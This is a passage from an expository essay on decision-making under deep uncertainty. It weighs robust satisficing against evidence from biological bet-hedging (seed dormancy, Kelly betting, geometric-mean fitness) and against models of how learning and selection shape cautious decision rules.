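The voting argument succeeds against the domain criterion but does not establish that agents should satisfice. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that some other voting method without a threshold may be better than both. One candidate is to score every option by its expected utility under each distribution and add up the scores. This method avoids vote splitting and gives proper credit to an option like E, which narrowly misses the threshold under every distribution. An agent that can measure its set of distributions well enough to count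 approvals can also calculate this total. But choosing the option with the highest total is equivalent to maximizing expected utility under the average of the distributions, which is what robust satisficing was supposed to replace.

### The missing track record

Some of these disputes would matter less if robust satisficing had a record of good results. RDM's developers wrote that the claim that it improves decisions "must be empirically tested." Mogensen and Thorstad reply that nobody can test this yet for long-term policy, because the methods are recent and their effects will take decades or longer to appear. Existing evaluations of RDM cover how decision-makers use its tools and what they think of them. Good evidence shows that traditional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but that evidence does not favor robust satisficing over other alternatives to forecasting.

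Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for the rule in long-term policy must rest mainly on its intuitive appeal. Tests like those of Long and colleagues are possible only where decisions repeat and results arrive quickly. In those conditions an agent can also learn the probabilities, so it has less need for a different rule.

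## Bet-hedging in living things

Robust satisficing may lack a track record, but living things have survived unpredictable conditions for billions of years, some in ways that look cautious. Annual plants in deserts face years when hardly any seedlings survive, and some of their seeds stay dormant in the soil even after good rain. A dormant seed gives up a season's reproduction, and the usual explanation for why natural selection hasn't eliminated dormancy is *bet-hedging*. A lineage (an organism and its descendants) can reproduce less on average in each generation and still grow faster in the long run. If this explanation is right, selection sometimes favors a hedged policy over one with a higher average, as the argument about capable agents requires.

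### The germination model

The biologist Dan Cohen worked out the mathematics of dormancy in 1966. In a simple version of his model, good and bad years are equally likely and nothing indicates which is coming. A seed that germinates leaves 4 seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. A dormant seed survives until the next year. If a fraction g of a lineage's seeds germinates each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by

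good year: 4g + (1 − g) = 1 + 3g

bad year: 1 − g

The average of these two factors is 1 + g, which is highest when every seed germinates. A lineage whose seeds all germinate doubles each year on average, but the first bad year ends it. After 20 years, it will have an average of about a million seeds for each one it started with. That average comes entirely from the one-in-a-million chance of 20 good years in a row, which would leave about a trillion seeds for each original one, while every other outcome leaves none.

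Growth multiplies from year to year, so over a long period a lineage's size depends on the product of its yearly factors. Biologists therefore use *geometric-mean fitness*, the constant yearly factor that would produce the same long-run growth. With two equally likely factors, it is the square root of their product:

G = √((1 + 3g)(1 − g)) = √(1 + 2g − 3g²)

The expression under the root is highest where its slope, 2 − 6g, is zero, so the best fraction is g = 1/3.

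| Fraction germinating | Good year | Bad year | Yearly average | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.155 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.118 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1 |
| All | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A lineage that germinates a third of its seeds each year doubles in a good year and loses a third in a bad one, so ten good years and ten bad ones multiply it by about 18. A lineage that germinates two thirds triples in a good year and loses two thirds in a bad one. Its average yearly growth is higher, but after the same twenty years it is only the size it started.

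This result depends on all the seeds having the same luck. If rain fell in small patches and each seed had its own luck, about half of a large number of seeds would succeed every year, and a lineage that germinated them all would reliably double. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d Decision* explains that bet-hedging makes no sense for roundworms when their luck is uncorrelated. Each worm should then do whatever maximizes its own average contribution to later generations. When all the worms have the same luck, the genes they have in common may do best if some worms make choices that are bad for themselves. Real environments fall between these extremes.

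In the model, a dormant seed always leaves one seed, while a germinating seed leaves two on average but either succeeds fully or leaves none. Only the lineage as a whole is hedged, because some of its seeds stay dormant while others germinate.

### Kelly's bettor and Samuelson's objection

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, had solved the same problem for gamblers in 1956. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, set out the parallel. A gambler who bets over and over, and wants the highest expected wealth, will stake everything each time and sooner or later lose it all. Kelly proposed maximizing the long-run growth rate instead. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of b for each unit staked, the best fraction of wealth to stake is

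f = p − (1 − p)/b

A germinating seed is a bet of 1 that returns 4 in a good year, for a profit of 3. When p is 1/2, the formula gives 1/2 − (1/2)/3 = 1/3, which matches Cohen's model.

The statistician Leo Breiman later proved that if the bets continue forever, the ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to that of someone with an essentially different strategy is certain to grow without limit. He also proved that Kelly's rule minimizes the expected time to reach a very large fortune.

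The economist Paul Samuelson objected that these theorems do not show that everyone who bets repeatedly should follow Kelly's rule, because a bettor who is almost sure to end up with more money does not necessarily have the higher expected utility. Suppose a bettor's utility is the square root of wealth. At the odds in the germination model, this bettor should stake two thirds of their wealth in every round, however many rounds there are. After 100 rounds, a rival who follows Kelly's rule will be ahead more than 99% of the time, but in the remaining cases the bolder bettor is so far ahead that the larger stake still gives them higher expected utility. A more cautious bettor, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, should stake only about 15%. Kelly's rule maximizes expected utility for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

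Samuelson's objection is correct about advice, but it matters less for predicting evolution. In *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, Okabe and Yoshimura (2022) point out that investors can decide how much growth to trade for safety, whereas no one makes that decision in biology. If two types of plant have different long-run growth rates, the faster-growing type will almost certainly be more common after enough years. So bet-hedging can help explain which types of organism exist, but this doesn't show that an agent with its own goals should imitate them.

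Many gamblers who accept Kelly's reasoning still find his stakes too risky. According to Tal and Tran, they use "fractional Kelly", staking less than the formula recommends, because a Kelly bettor's wealth can fall very far before it recovers. They also have only estimates of the probabilities, and a bettor who overestimates the chance of winning will bet too much. In the germination model, halving the best fraction to 1/6 reduces the long-run growth factor from 1.155 to 1.118. Raising the fraction to 1/2 reduces growth by the same amount but makes the lineage's size far more variable, with half its seeds lost in a bad year instead of a sixth.

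### Hedging, plasticity and insurance

The model's plants practice *diversified* bet-hedging, in which a genotype produces different kinds of individuals so that some will suit whatever conditions arrive. In *conservative* bet-hedging, each individual does fairly well in all conditions but never very well. If every seed germinated and left 2 seeds in a good year and an average of 2/3 of a seed in a bad year, the lineage would grow exactly as fast as the one that germinates a third of its seeds, but none of its members would take an all-or-nothing gamble. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, 2008) describes these as two ways of being a generalist, one for individuals and the other for genotypes.

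Organisms can also respond to a cue, which biologists call *plasticity*. If autumn rain always revealed whether the coming year would be good, the plants could germinate every seed before good years and none before bad ones. They would then grow by a factor of 2 a year in the long run without hedging. If the cue is right only 80% of the time, they still need to hedge. By Kelly's formula, the plants should then germinate about 73% of their seeds after a promising autumn and none after an unpromising one. Their growth factor would be about 1.39, well above the 1.155 that hedging achieves alone. Simons (2014) expects plasticity and bet-hedging to evolve together because most environments are partly predictable, and notes that biologists have mostly studied them separately.

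A third kind of caution is *insurance*, which Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) distinguish from bet-hedging in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*. A small bird in winter needs fat to stay warm overnight, but the weight makes it less nimble when a predator attacks. Such birds store more fat when temperatures or food supplies are more variable. Starving is so much worse than being slightly too heavy that the extra fat raises the bird's own average success, so a maximizer would store it too.

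To separate the two effects, Haaland and colleagues calculate which trait gives the highest arithmetic average and which gives the highest geometric mean, and count only the difference between them as bet-hedging. For example, a bird might breed a few days later than is ideal in a typical year, because chicks that hatch before the food arrives will all die. Some of that delay raises its average number of surviving chicks, so the bird is hedging only if it waits past the date that maximizes that average. A biologist therefore cannot tell from cautious behavior alone whether an animal has given up any average success.

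### Evidence from the field and the laboratory

Proving bet-hedging requires records over many generations, and Viney and Reece (2013) observe in *Adaptive noise* that such proof is often missing. In their example, one individual has 10, 30, 50 and 30 offspring over four breeding seasons, and another has 15, 29, 42 and 29. The first has the higher arithmetic mean, 30 against 28.75, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 26.98 against 25.90. Someone who studied only one of the last three seasons would conclude that the first was fitter.

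In a 2011 review, the biologist Andrew Simons sorted more than 100 studies of possible bet-hedging into six grades of evidence. The lowest grade requires only identifying a trait that might be a hedge. Higher grades require evidence connecting the trait to unpredictable conditions. The highest requires measuring how the trait affects fitness under natural variation and showing that the amount of hedging matches what that variation favors. The studies covered organisms from 16 phyla, the major divisions of life, but most fell into the weaker grades.

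Desert annuals are among the few cases with strong evidence of bet-hedging. Using 22 years of records on ten species in the Sonoran Desert, the ecologist Lawrence Venable found that the species with the most variable reproductive success had the smallest fractions of their seeds germinate, as Cohen's model predicts. In 2014, Jennifer Gremer and Venable fitted population models to data on 12 species and calculated the best germination fraction for each. Delayed germination met the definition of bet-hedging in all 12, and the predicted fractions were close to the observed ones once the models included competition between plants.

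The correlation between risk and dormancy has another possible explanation. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection leads to evolution towards wider population size fluctuation* suggests that dormancy may have caused the variation in growth instead of evolving in response to it. A species with many seeds safely in the soil can survive bad years, so mutations that make its growth more erratic can spread. This is a reasonable doubt about how the pattern arose, but it does not affect Gremer and Venable's calculation that dormancy benefits these plants now.

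An experiment can establish which came first, because the experimenter controls the variation. Graham, Smith and Simons ran one in 2014 with the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, whose spores can germinate or stay dormant. They exposed the fungus to five regimes that differed in how often unpredictable bad "years" occurred. If selection maximized the arithmetic average, dormancy should have disappeared wherever bad years were in the minority. Instead, the dormant fraction rose or fell until it was roughly proportional to the frequency of bad years. This is probably the most direct support for Cohen's model, although the seasons were artificial.

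In a 2009 experiment, bacteria evolved bet-hedging from scratch. Microbiologists kept 12 populations in conditions that continually favored new forms. At first, each new form arose by a new mutation. In two of the populations, however, a genotype evolved whose cells switched rapidly and at random between forms, and it persisted. One of these genotypes differed from its ancestor by nine mutations. The last mutation was enough to cause the switching, but it was beneficial only because of earlier mutations. Selection can therefore create a hedge as well as preserve one, but the other ten populations did not evolve one under the same conditions. The experiment also rewarded change every time, so it was more regular than most natural environments.

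*Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* lists several requirements for a convincing laboratory demonstration of bet-hedging. The organisms must be genetically identical, because genetic differences can also make a population diverse. The environment must change so unpredictably that sensing and responding to it would be a net disadvantage. Cell lineages must also be able to switch back and forth between forms.

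A study of fruit flies shows how hard it is to meet such standards with wild animals. Individual flies differ in how strongly they prefer light. *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila* (Kain, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used weather data to model how flies with different temperature preferences would survive and reproduce, and found that bet-hedging might explain the differences. If so, flies from places with changeable weather should differ from one another more than those from places with a stable climate.

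Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021), in *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested this prediction with flies from Finland and Kenya. They caught wild flies at five sites in each country, at least five kilometers apart, and raised the offspring in identical conditions. Each of the offspring then chose 40 times between a lit and an unlit corridor. The 256 untreated Kenyan flies chose the light 80% of the time, and the 255 Finnish flies 68%. The Kenyan flies varied about 1.3 times as much as they would by chance if they all had the same preference, and the Finnish flies about 1.65 times as much.

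Krams and colleagues also fed some flies a substance that the brain turns into serotonin, a chemical messenger, and fed others a drug that blocks serotonin production. The substance reduced the variation among Finnish flies to about 1.4 times the level expected by chance, and the drug raised it among Kenyan flies to nearly 1.6 times. So serotonin appears to suppress the variation, which suggests how natural selection could adjust it.

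The difference between the populations fits the theory, but Finland and Kenya differ in many ways besides the predictability of their weather, including diet. The flies were offspring of wild parents and not genetically identical, so their genes could explain some of the variation. The experiment also did not measure whether variable offspring helped a Finnish lineage survive. Krams and colleagues claim only the lowest three of Simons's six grades.

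Some results go against the theory. Annual killifish live in pools that dry up, and their eggs survive in the mud until the next rains. Their embryos develop at different rates, which would be a sensible hedge against unpredictable rains, but *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability in annual killifishes* (2021) finds no connection between this variation and how unpredictable the environment is.

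A negative result for one trait is hard to interpret, because one hedge can make another unnecessary. *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* (2020) models plants that can spread their germination both across years and within a season. Seeds that sprout early in the season have an advantage unless the growing season starts late. A lineage without dormant seeds has to produce some late sprouters, or a late start will eventually wipe it out. If more seeds stay dormant from year to year, the lineage does best to take more risk within each season. One hedge could also be replacing another in killifish, but this possibility makes the theory harder to refute, since a biologist can explain a missing hedge by supposing that the organism has a different one.

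### Where geometric-mean fitness goes wrong

Geometric-mean fitness describes growth over unlimited time in a population whose size need not be a whole number. Real populations consist of whole individuals, and a lineage ends when the last one dies. The policy with the fastest long-run growth may therefore not be the one most likely to prevent extinction.

Okabe and Yoshimura illustrate this with the cabbage butterfly, which lays eggs in two kinds of habitat. In the richer habitat, a lineage multiplies by 5 with probability 2/3 and by 0.005 with probability 1/3, because grazing animals may destroy the plants. In the poorer habitat, it always multiplies by 0.7. A lineage that used only the rich habitat would have the highest average multiplier, but in the long run it would shrink by half each year. One that used only the poor habitat would shrink by 30% a year. A lineage that lays 62% of its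 eggs in the rich habitat and the rest in the poor one grows by about 45% a year in the long run, because the eggs in the poor habitat keep enough of the lineage alive to multiply in the next good year.

This mixture maximizes long-run growth. Okabe and Yoshimura calculate that a lineage should lay only 41% of its eggs in the rich habitat to minimize its chance of falling below some very small size after a long time. Their measure divides the average logarithm of growth by its standard deviation, so it penalizes variation more heavily. The difference can be larger for a gambler. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, Kelly's formula recommends staking 20% of one's wealth, while their measure recommends not betting.

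Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that started with 100 members and in which every individual left a random whole number of offspring. In one example, lineages that split their offspring between a steady habitat and a better but riskier one survived best, as bet-hedging theory predicts, but the best split depended on how many generations the simulation ran.

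In another example, the lineage with the lower geometric mean was more likely to survive in the long run, contrary to the theory. A specialist lineage multiplied by 1 or 0.6, depending on the year, and a mixed lineage by 0.8 or 0.79. The specialist had a slightly higher average, but the mixed lineage had a higher geometric mean, about 0.795 against 0.775. The mixed lineage was more likely to survive for the first 30 generations, but the specialist was after about 40.

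This happened because both lineages were shrinking. A steady decline leads to extinction at a predictable time, while a more variable lineage has some chance of a lucky run. For the same reason, the agent in the earlier example that needed a reward of at least 11 chose the most variable slot machine. When Okabe and colleagues compared three lineages with the same geometric mean of 0.775, the most variable was the most likely to survive beyond about 15 generations.

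The reversal is small. Given the growth factors, at most about 1.3% of either type could still have been alive after 40 generations, and Okabe and colleagues needed a million simulated populations to detect the difference. They conclude that geometric-mean fitness remains a useful guide. Their result matters most for small populations that are already in decline.

Population size also affects whether a hedging type can spread. Under the classical rule, bet-hedging evolves if and only if its geometric-mean fitness is higher than the existing type's. Proulx and Day argued that this rule is incomplete for finite populations, and that biologists should also calculate the probability of *fixation*, in which a new type completely replaces the old one. Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, challenged the rule with models that include chance. Okabe and colleagues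 report that, in the version published in 2025, the rule's prediction can reverse in a population of around 100 when the two types' geometric means differ by about 0.01.

Even in a large population, a cautious type's long-run advantage may take a very long time to appear. Stearns (2000), citing Samuelson, warns that if disasters are rare enough, a risk-taking type may outcompete a more cautious one for hundreds or even thousands of generations. Geometric-mean fitness would correctly predict the eventual winner but would be wrong about which type was ahead for most of the population's history.

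Tal and Tran defend growth maximization over shorter periods. They model two lineages that compete in the same changing environment. A lineage wins if it avoids extinction and is larger than its rival at the end of a set period. If both maximize long-run growth, neither can improve its chance of winning by changing its policy, and no other single policy has this property. The result holds for a period of any length, as long as the risk of extinction is low. But if one lineage uses a different policy, the other's best response may also be something other than maximizing growth. The defense applies to competition between lineages that already maximize long-run growth, and does not guarantee that every population will come to do so.

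### Tuned to past variation

A lineage that hedges well is adapted to a particular pattern of good and bad years. If the plants in the germination model evolved where three years in four were good, they would germinate two thirds of their seeds. The lineage would stop growing if good years then became only as common as bad ones. A lineage that evolved with nine good years in ten would germinate about 87% of its seeds and shrink by roughly 30% a year after the same change. Plants from a place with more bad years would do better, since a lineage that keeps too many seeds dormant in this model may miss opportunities but does not shrink. Keeping more seeds dormant helps when bad years become more frequent, but it would not help against a new fungus that killed dormant seeds.

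In *Alternative responses to rare selection events*, Haaland and Botero (2019) simulated birds nesting among reeds beside a river to see what happens when the environment changes. Higher nests lose more chicks to predators, but floods destroy every nest below the water level. In an ordinary year, a nest on the ground loses no chicks to predators and one just above the usual flood level loses about 40%. Each population began with 5,000 birds whose nests were at random heights, and evolved for 2,000 generations. Haaland and Botero then made the floods higher, more frequent or more widespread, and followed the birds for another 200 generations.

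Birds that bred only a few times in their lives, and whose whole population flooded at once, usually evolved to nest just above the water. These hedgers coped well when floods became more frequent or more widespread. But when the water rose higher than before, many of their populations died out, because their nests were too low and selection had removed most of the variation in nest height that might have helped them adapt. Higher floods made no difference to populations that nested on the ground, since they already lost every flooded nest, but more frequent or widespread floods could drive them extinct.

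The running example of options A, B and C has the same problem if we treat its payoffs as growth factors for a lineage. Option A then has a geometric mean of zero because it yields nothing in State 4. The geometric mean is about 56 for B and 51 for C, so selection would favor B. If State 4 had never occurred in the lineage's history, and the other three states had kept their relative frequencies, the geometric means would be about 61 for A, 58 for B and 57 for C. Selection would then favor A, and the lineage would disappear the first time State 4 occurred. Bet-hedging protects a lineage from the kinds of variation that have shaped it, so it is not a general remedy for a misspecified model or for unawareness.

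Selection may even remove a hedge against a disaster that has happened before, if such disasters are far enough apart. When floods affected every nest but came only about one year in twenty, birds that nested lower often replaced the hedgers between floods. Many of those populations then died out when a flood came. Faster evolution sometimes made this worse by giving the lower-nesting birds more opportunity to take over.

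Bet-hedging is therefore weaker support for robust satisficing than it seems. No growth rate in the plant model counts as good enough, because a lineage that grew by a factor of 1.14 a year would eventually lose out to one that grew by 1.155. Selection in such cases favors whatever maximizes long-run growth, given how often different conditions actually occur. The biology supports the narrower claim that maximizing the average result in each period can be ruinous when gains compound and one disaster can strike everything at once.

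Many agents can recover from a single loss. Haaland and Botero found that birds usually evolved to nest on the ground if they had several nesting attempts in a lifetime or if floods reached only some of the nests. Losing one brood did not end the lineage, since other nests made up for it. For these birds, selection favored the policy that did best on average, which was to ignore the floods.

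## Whether learning and selection favour cautious agents

Desert plants evolved to hedge but many of the simulated birds did not, so natural selection does not push every organism toward caution. The argument about capable agents depends on a more general tendency. Premise 3 is that learning, selection or reflection moves such agents toward whatever does better, and premise 4 is that they will therefore end up with robust, hedged or satisficing policies. Economists and philosophers have built models that test these premises fairly directly. Some follow one agent as it discovers that its own models are wrong, and others have decision rules or traders compete.

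### An agent that learns to doubt its models

Bayes' rule tells an agent which of its models fits best, but not whether they all fit badly. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that checks this too. The agent chooses among the same actions again and again, observes the results, and updates the probabilities of its models by Bayes' rule. It scores each action by robust control under every model, then averages the scores using those probabilities. Hansen and Sargent's agent had a fixed level of distrust, λ. Lanzani's agent sets it from experience:

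λ = L / (c × t)

Here t is the number of past periods and c is a positive constant. L is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of all the agent's observations under the best-fitting distribution divided by their probability under the best-fitting of the agent's own models. L is zero if one of those models fits as well as any distribution could.

In Lanzani's simplest example, an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. It gets 1 for a correct bet, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for staying out. It has two models of the coin, which put the chance of heads at 90% and 40%. The true chance is 60%. The 40% model is closer to the truth (its relative entropy is about 0.08, against 0.31 for the other), so an expected utility maximizer becomes more and more convinced of it as data accumulate. The maximizer then bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 per toss on average.

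For an agent that follows Lanzani's rule, L/t settles at about 0.08, so λ settles at about 0.08/c. Under the 40% model, the robust score for betting on tails is negative if λ is above 0.41. An agent with c = 0.1 has a λ of about 0.8, so it stops betting. It no longer loses, but it never discovers that betting on heads would earn 0.2 per toss.

### Safe when wrong, no regret when right

Lanzani asks for two properties in a rule for setting λ. The rule is *safe* if, whatever the truth is, the agent's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below what it could have guaranteed itself, which is 0 in the coin example. The rule is *consistent* if, whenever one of the agent's models is right or very nearly right, that average is at most slightly below the best action's.

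The coin example shows that expected utility maximization is not safe. Robust control with a fixed λ cannot meet both conditions either. If λ is below 0.41, the agent bets on tails and loses. A λ above 0.41 prevents that loss, but also keeps the agent out when heads really does come up 40% of the time and betting on tails would earn 0.2 per toss. Lanzani's rule handles both cases. When the 40% model is right, L/t shrinks toward zero, so the agent's distrust fades and it bets.

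Lanzani proves that, under some conditions, an agent can have both properties in any given problem by using this rule with a suitable c. In some problems, every rule that makes distrust grow much faster or much slower than L/t lacks one of the two. These results strongly support adjustable caution. Lanzani connects them to Savage, whose agent reasons within a small world while remembering that it is a simplification.

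However, this depends on choosing a suitable c. If c is 0.3 in the coin example, λ settles at about 0.27 and the agent loses money on tails forever. Lanzani notes that no single c is guaranteed to work in every problem. An agent facing an unfamiliar problem therefore has much the same difficulty choosing c as Hansen and Sargent's agent had choosing λ.

### Lenient, demanding and sophisticated agents

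Agents can react in other ways when their models fit the data poorly. Lanzani works out the long-run outcome for each kind of agent if it settles on one action whose results its models cannot fully explain.

- A *lenient* agent puts too much of the misfit down to chance, so its λ becomes tiny relative to L/t. It ends up maximizing expected utility under the model closest to the truth, like the agent that bets on tails.
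- A *demanding* agent treats small discrepancies as serious failures. Its λ might be L/√t, which keeps growing if the models are even slightly wrong. It ends up choosing by the worst case among all the outcomes its models allow.
- A *statistically sophisticated* agent uses L/(c × t). It ends up using robust control, with a λ that reflects how badly its best model fits.

Suppose heads comes up 90% of the time and the agent's closest model puts the probability at 89%. Betting on heads earns 0.8 per toss on average, and the model's error hardly matters. The sophisticated agent with c at 0.1 has a λ of about 0.005 and keeps betting. The demanding agent will eventually stop, because L grows by about 0.0005 per toss and L/√t has no upper limit. But this takes around 16 million tosses, so a long-run result may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves for most of its existence.

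When an agent settles on an action, one of its models may exactly fit the results of that action. If the agent then stops distrusting its models, it ends up maximizing expected utility. Its choice may still be poor, because it can be wrong about actions it no longer takes.

Some evidence suggests that people lose confidence in models that fit badly. Lanzani cites an experiment by Esponda and colleagues in which participants faced the same problem 200 times. Those who started with a wrong model came to rely on it less but did not abandon it, and participants without a wrong model came much closer to the best choice. This support is indirect because the experiment was not designed to test Lanzani's theory.

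### Cycles between bold and safe actions

A sophisticated agent may never settle on one action. In Lanzani's main application, a central bank chooses between a conservative policy and an aggressive one that accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment. The bank's models leave out the fact that the aggressive policy also makes inflation more variable.

While the bank follows the conservative policy, its models predict well, so λ falls until the aggressive policy looks better. Inflation then swings more than the models predict, λ rises, and the bank returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani proves that if c is small enough, the bank cannot settle on either policy. It spends more time on the aggressive one if inflation really does produce a larger reduction in unemployment. Economists have documented such cycles in actual monetary policy, although the model is too simple to show that this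 mechanism caused them.

*Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) adds a preference for simple worst cases, meaning ones that concentrate probability on a few outcomes. A worst case in which the bad outcome is very likely makes a risky action look much worse, but it can't make an action look worse if its payoff is the same in every outcome. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent with a strong enough preference for simplicity stops cycling and stays with the safe action. This raises its long-run payoff when the safe action is better, but when the risky action is better, the agent stays with the worse one.

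An agent that distrusts its own beliefs can correct a mistake without understanding it. Suppose a worker who earns 1 pays a quarter of it in tax and keeps 0.75. A worker who earns 2 pays half in tax and puts in extra effort that is as bad as losing another 0.4, which leaves 0.6. Earning 1 is better, but a worker who earns 2 and assumes that the tax rate is the same at every income expects only 0.5 from earning 1, and so keeps working too much. If the tax bills vary in ways this worker cannot explain, distrust is a reason to earn less and be less exposed to that variation, which leads the worker to the better choice. Lanzani cites a study by Rees-Jones and Taubinsky in which about 40% of people had beliefs that fit this mistake, but 20% fewer acted on it.

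In another of Lanzani's examples, distrust can make a buyer's mistake worse. The buyer doesn't realize that sellers of better goods hold out for higher prices, and so bids too low for goods of uncertain quality. Distrust makes buying even less attractive, because bidding nothing is the only action with a certain result.

The theory covers a fairly narrow kind of misspecification. It assumes that the world does not change, that the agent considers only the current period's payoff, and that the agent's models allow for every outcome that can happen. The proof that the sophisticated rule is safe and consistent also excludes bandit problems, where the agent learns about an action only by trying it. Lanzani reports that an extension covers these problems for sufficiently patient agents.

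More importantly for premise 3, each agent's way of reacting to misfit is fixed, so a lenient agent in the model never becomes a sophisticated one. Lanzani shows which rule does well, but not whether agents come to adopt it.

### Decision rules in competition

In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) simulate direct competition between decision rules. 200 agents move around a grid of 400 squares, each with its own randomly generated decision problem. Payoffs range from 0 to 100. After 50 rounds, the 10% of agents with the lowest total payoffs die. Each replacement gets a decision rule at random, with probability equal to that rule's share of all payoffs earned. A trial lasts up to 500 of these generations, and they ran 100 trials for each setting.

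Every problem comes with a set of probability distributions, and the agents use it in different ways.

- Expected utility maximizers each take one distribution at random from the set and maximize under it.
- MaxMinEU agents judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the set.
- Regret minimizers compare each option's expected utility with the best available under the same distribution, and pick the option whose largest shortfall across the set is smallest.
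- Random agents ignore the set and serve as a control.

With the running example's three distributions, the largest shortfall is 20 for option A, 14 for B and 10.5 for C, so a regret minimizer picks C, whereas a MaxMinEU agent picks B. Galeazzi and Rich also tested a second version of regret, which compares options state by state before averaging, but only in problems that agents face alone. In the games, they added an altruist, which maximizes the sum of both players' payoffs.

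The strongest rules were as follows.

| Setting | 3 actions | 5 actions | 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Regret | Expected utility | Expected utility |
| Random games between two agents | Roughly even | Expected utility | Expected utility |
| Coordination games | MaxMinEU | MaxMinEU or regret | MaxMinEU or regret |

When agents faced problems alone, the winning rule usually took over the whole population. In random games, the cautious rules did somewhat better, and each survived in about 20% of trials with seven actions. In coordination games, where the best reply to any action is the same action, MaxMinEU or regret minimization quickly took over every time.

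A *stag hunt* illustrates the difference that other agents make. Two hunters each get 3 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after hares gets 2 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. If the hunters know nothing about each other, MaxMinEU agents and regret minimizers all hunt hares. A maximizer hunts the stag if it thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. Suppose the three rules are equally common and a maximizer's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then one hunter in nine goes after the stag, and those who do average 0.33 instead of the 2 they would get from hares.

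Part of the advantage is that cautious agents behave predictably, since two agents with the same set and rule always do the same thing. Galeazzi and Rich tested whether this explained the whole result. They first shifted each cautious agent's set by about five percentage points, so that the sets differed slightly, and little changed. They then gave all the maximizers in a given game the same distribution, so that they always coordinated with each other, but the maximizers still rarely survived.

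One reason is that maximizers often coordinated on a poor outcome. In the game below, the rows are one agent's actions, the columns are the other agent's actions, and the entries are the first agent's payoffs.

| | I | II | III |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| II | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| III | 0 | 1 | 13 |

With no information about the other player, MaxMinEU agents choose II, because it always yields at least 1, and regret minimizers choose III. Maximizers choose I if they all happen to expect the other player to choose it. Members of each group coordinate with one another, but maximizers get 11, while MaxMinEU agents get 12 and regret minimizers get 13. In many other games, the two cautious rules select the same action, so their followers also coordinate with each other.

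The results held up when Galeazzi and Rich replaced the grid with standard equations for evolving populations. The overall pattern was also the same with 13 actions, although maximizers did slightly better in some settings.

The simulations put maximizers at a disadvantage by giving them a distribution drawn at random from the set, which is a poor summary of the set. Suppose the three distributions in the running example are equally likely to be true. A maximizer that picks one at random chooses A a third of the time and B otherwise, for an average of 53. A maximizer that averages the three distributions first always chooses B and gets 54. When an agent is alone and only its average payoff counts, no rule that uses the same information can do better than averaging first. The success of regret minimizers with three actions therefore shows only that they do better than maximizers with arbitrary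 beliefs.

In the trials with agents acting alone, Galeazzi and Rich also made sure that the true distribution was in the set, so those trials are about ambiguity and do not test what happens when every model is wrong. In the games, the sets were not tied to what opponents did, and no agent learned from experience. A maximizer that kept track of its opponents in the stag hunt would soon notice that almost everyone hunts hares, and would then hunt hares too.

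### Risks that a whole population shares

In these simulations, an agent's payoff was its biological fitness, and types with high average payoffs spread. The germination model showed that such types may not spread when one bad year strikes an entire lineage. Robson (1996) showed in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility* that selection in a fixed environment favors the type with the most expected offspring, whose choices fit expected utility theory. In a changing environment, selection favors a type that is more averse to *shared* risks, which affect everyone at once, than to *individual* risks, which affect each member separately.

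Sadowski and Sarver (2020), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, give a simple example. Each individual has 2 or 4 offspring with equal probability. If the risk is individual, a large population triples every generation, so it grows ninefold in two. If the risk is shared, it typically grows only eightfold in two. Without further complications, selection favors the type with the highest geometric-mean fitness, which is also the type with the highest value of

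P(ω₁) ln(m₁) + P(ω₂) ln(m₂) + … + P(ωₙ) ln(mₙ)

Each ω is a condition that everyone shares, and m is the average number of offspring under it. The type averages individual risks as usual and takes logarithms only for shared risks.

Selection can favor individuals who choose what looks like the worse gamble. Compare a shared risk of having 2 or 4 offspring with an individual risk of having 2 or 3.8, with both results equally likely in each case. The first gamble gives an individual at least as good a chance of reaching any number of offspring. But it multiplies the population by about 2.83 per generation, while the second multiplies it by 2.9, so selection favors the second.

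Sadowski and Sarver suggest that this could be one origin of the aversion to ambiguity that Ellsberg found. In a simple example, everyone of one type bets on red in each generation, drawing separately from the same urn, and has 4 offspring after winning and 2 after losing. If half the balls are red, half the bettors win and the type triples. If each generation's urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, everyone wins or everyone loses, and the type grows more slowly in the long run. People often face ambiguity about something they share, such as the state of the economy or whether a medicine works, but Sadowski and Sarver grant that ambiguity and shared risk do not always go together. An agent without a lineage also gains nothing from this kind of caution.

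Selection for growth does not always favor caution, or even a single attitude to risk. Heller and Nehama, in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021), show that the fastest-growing population contains expected utility maximizers who differ in how averse they are to shared risk. The reason is similar to the one for germinating only a third of the seeds. A mixed population can accept part of a shared gamble, whereas individuals with the same attitude would all accept it or all refuse it.

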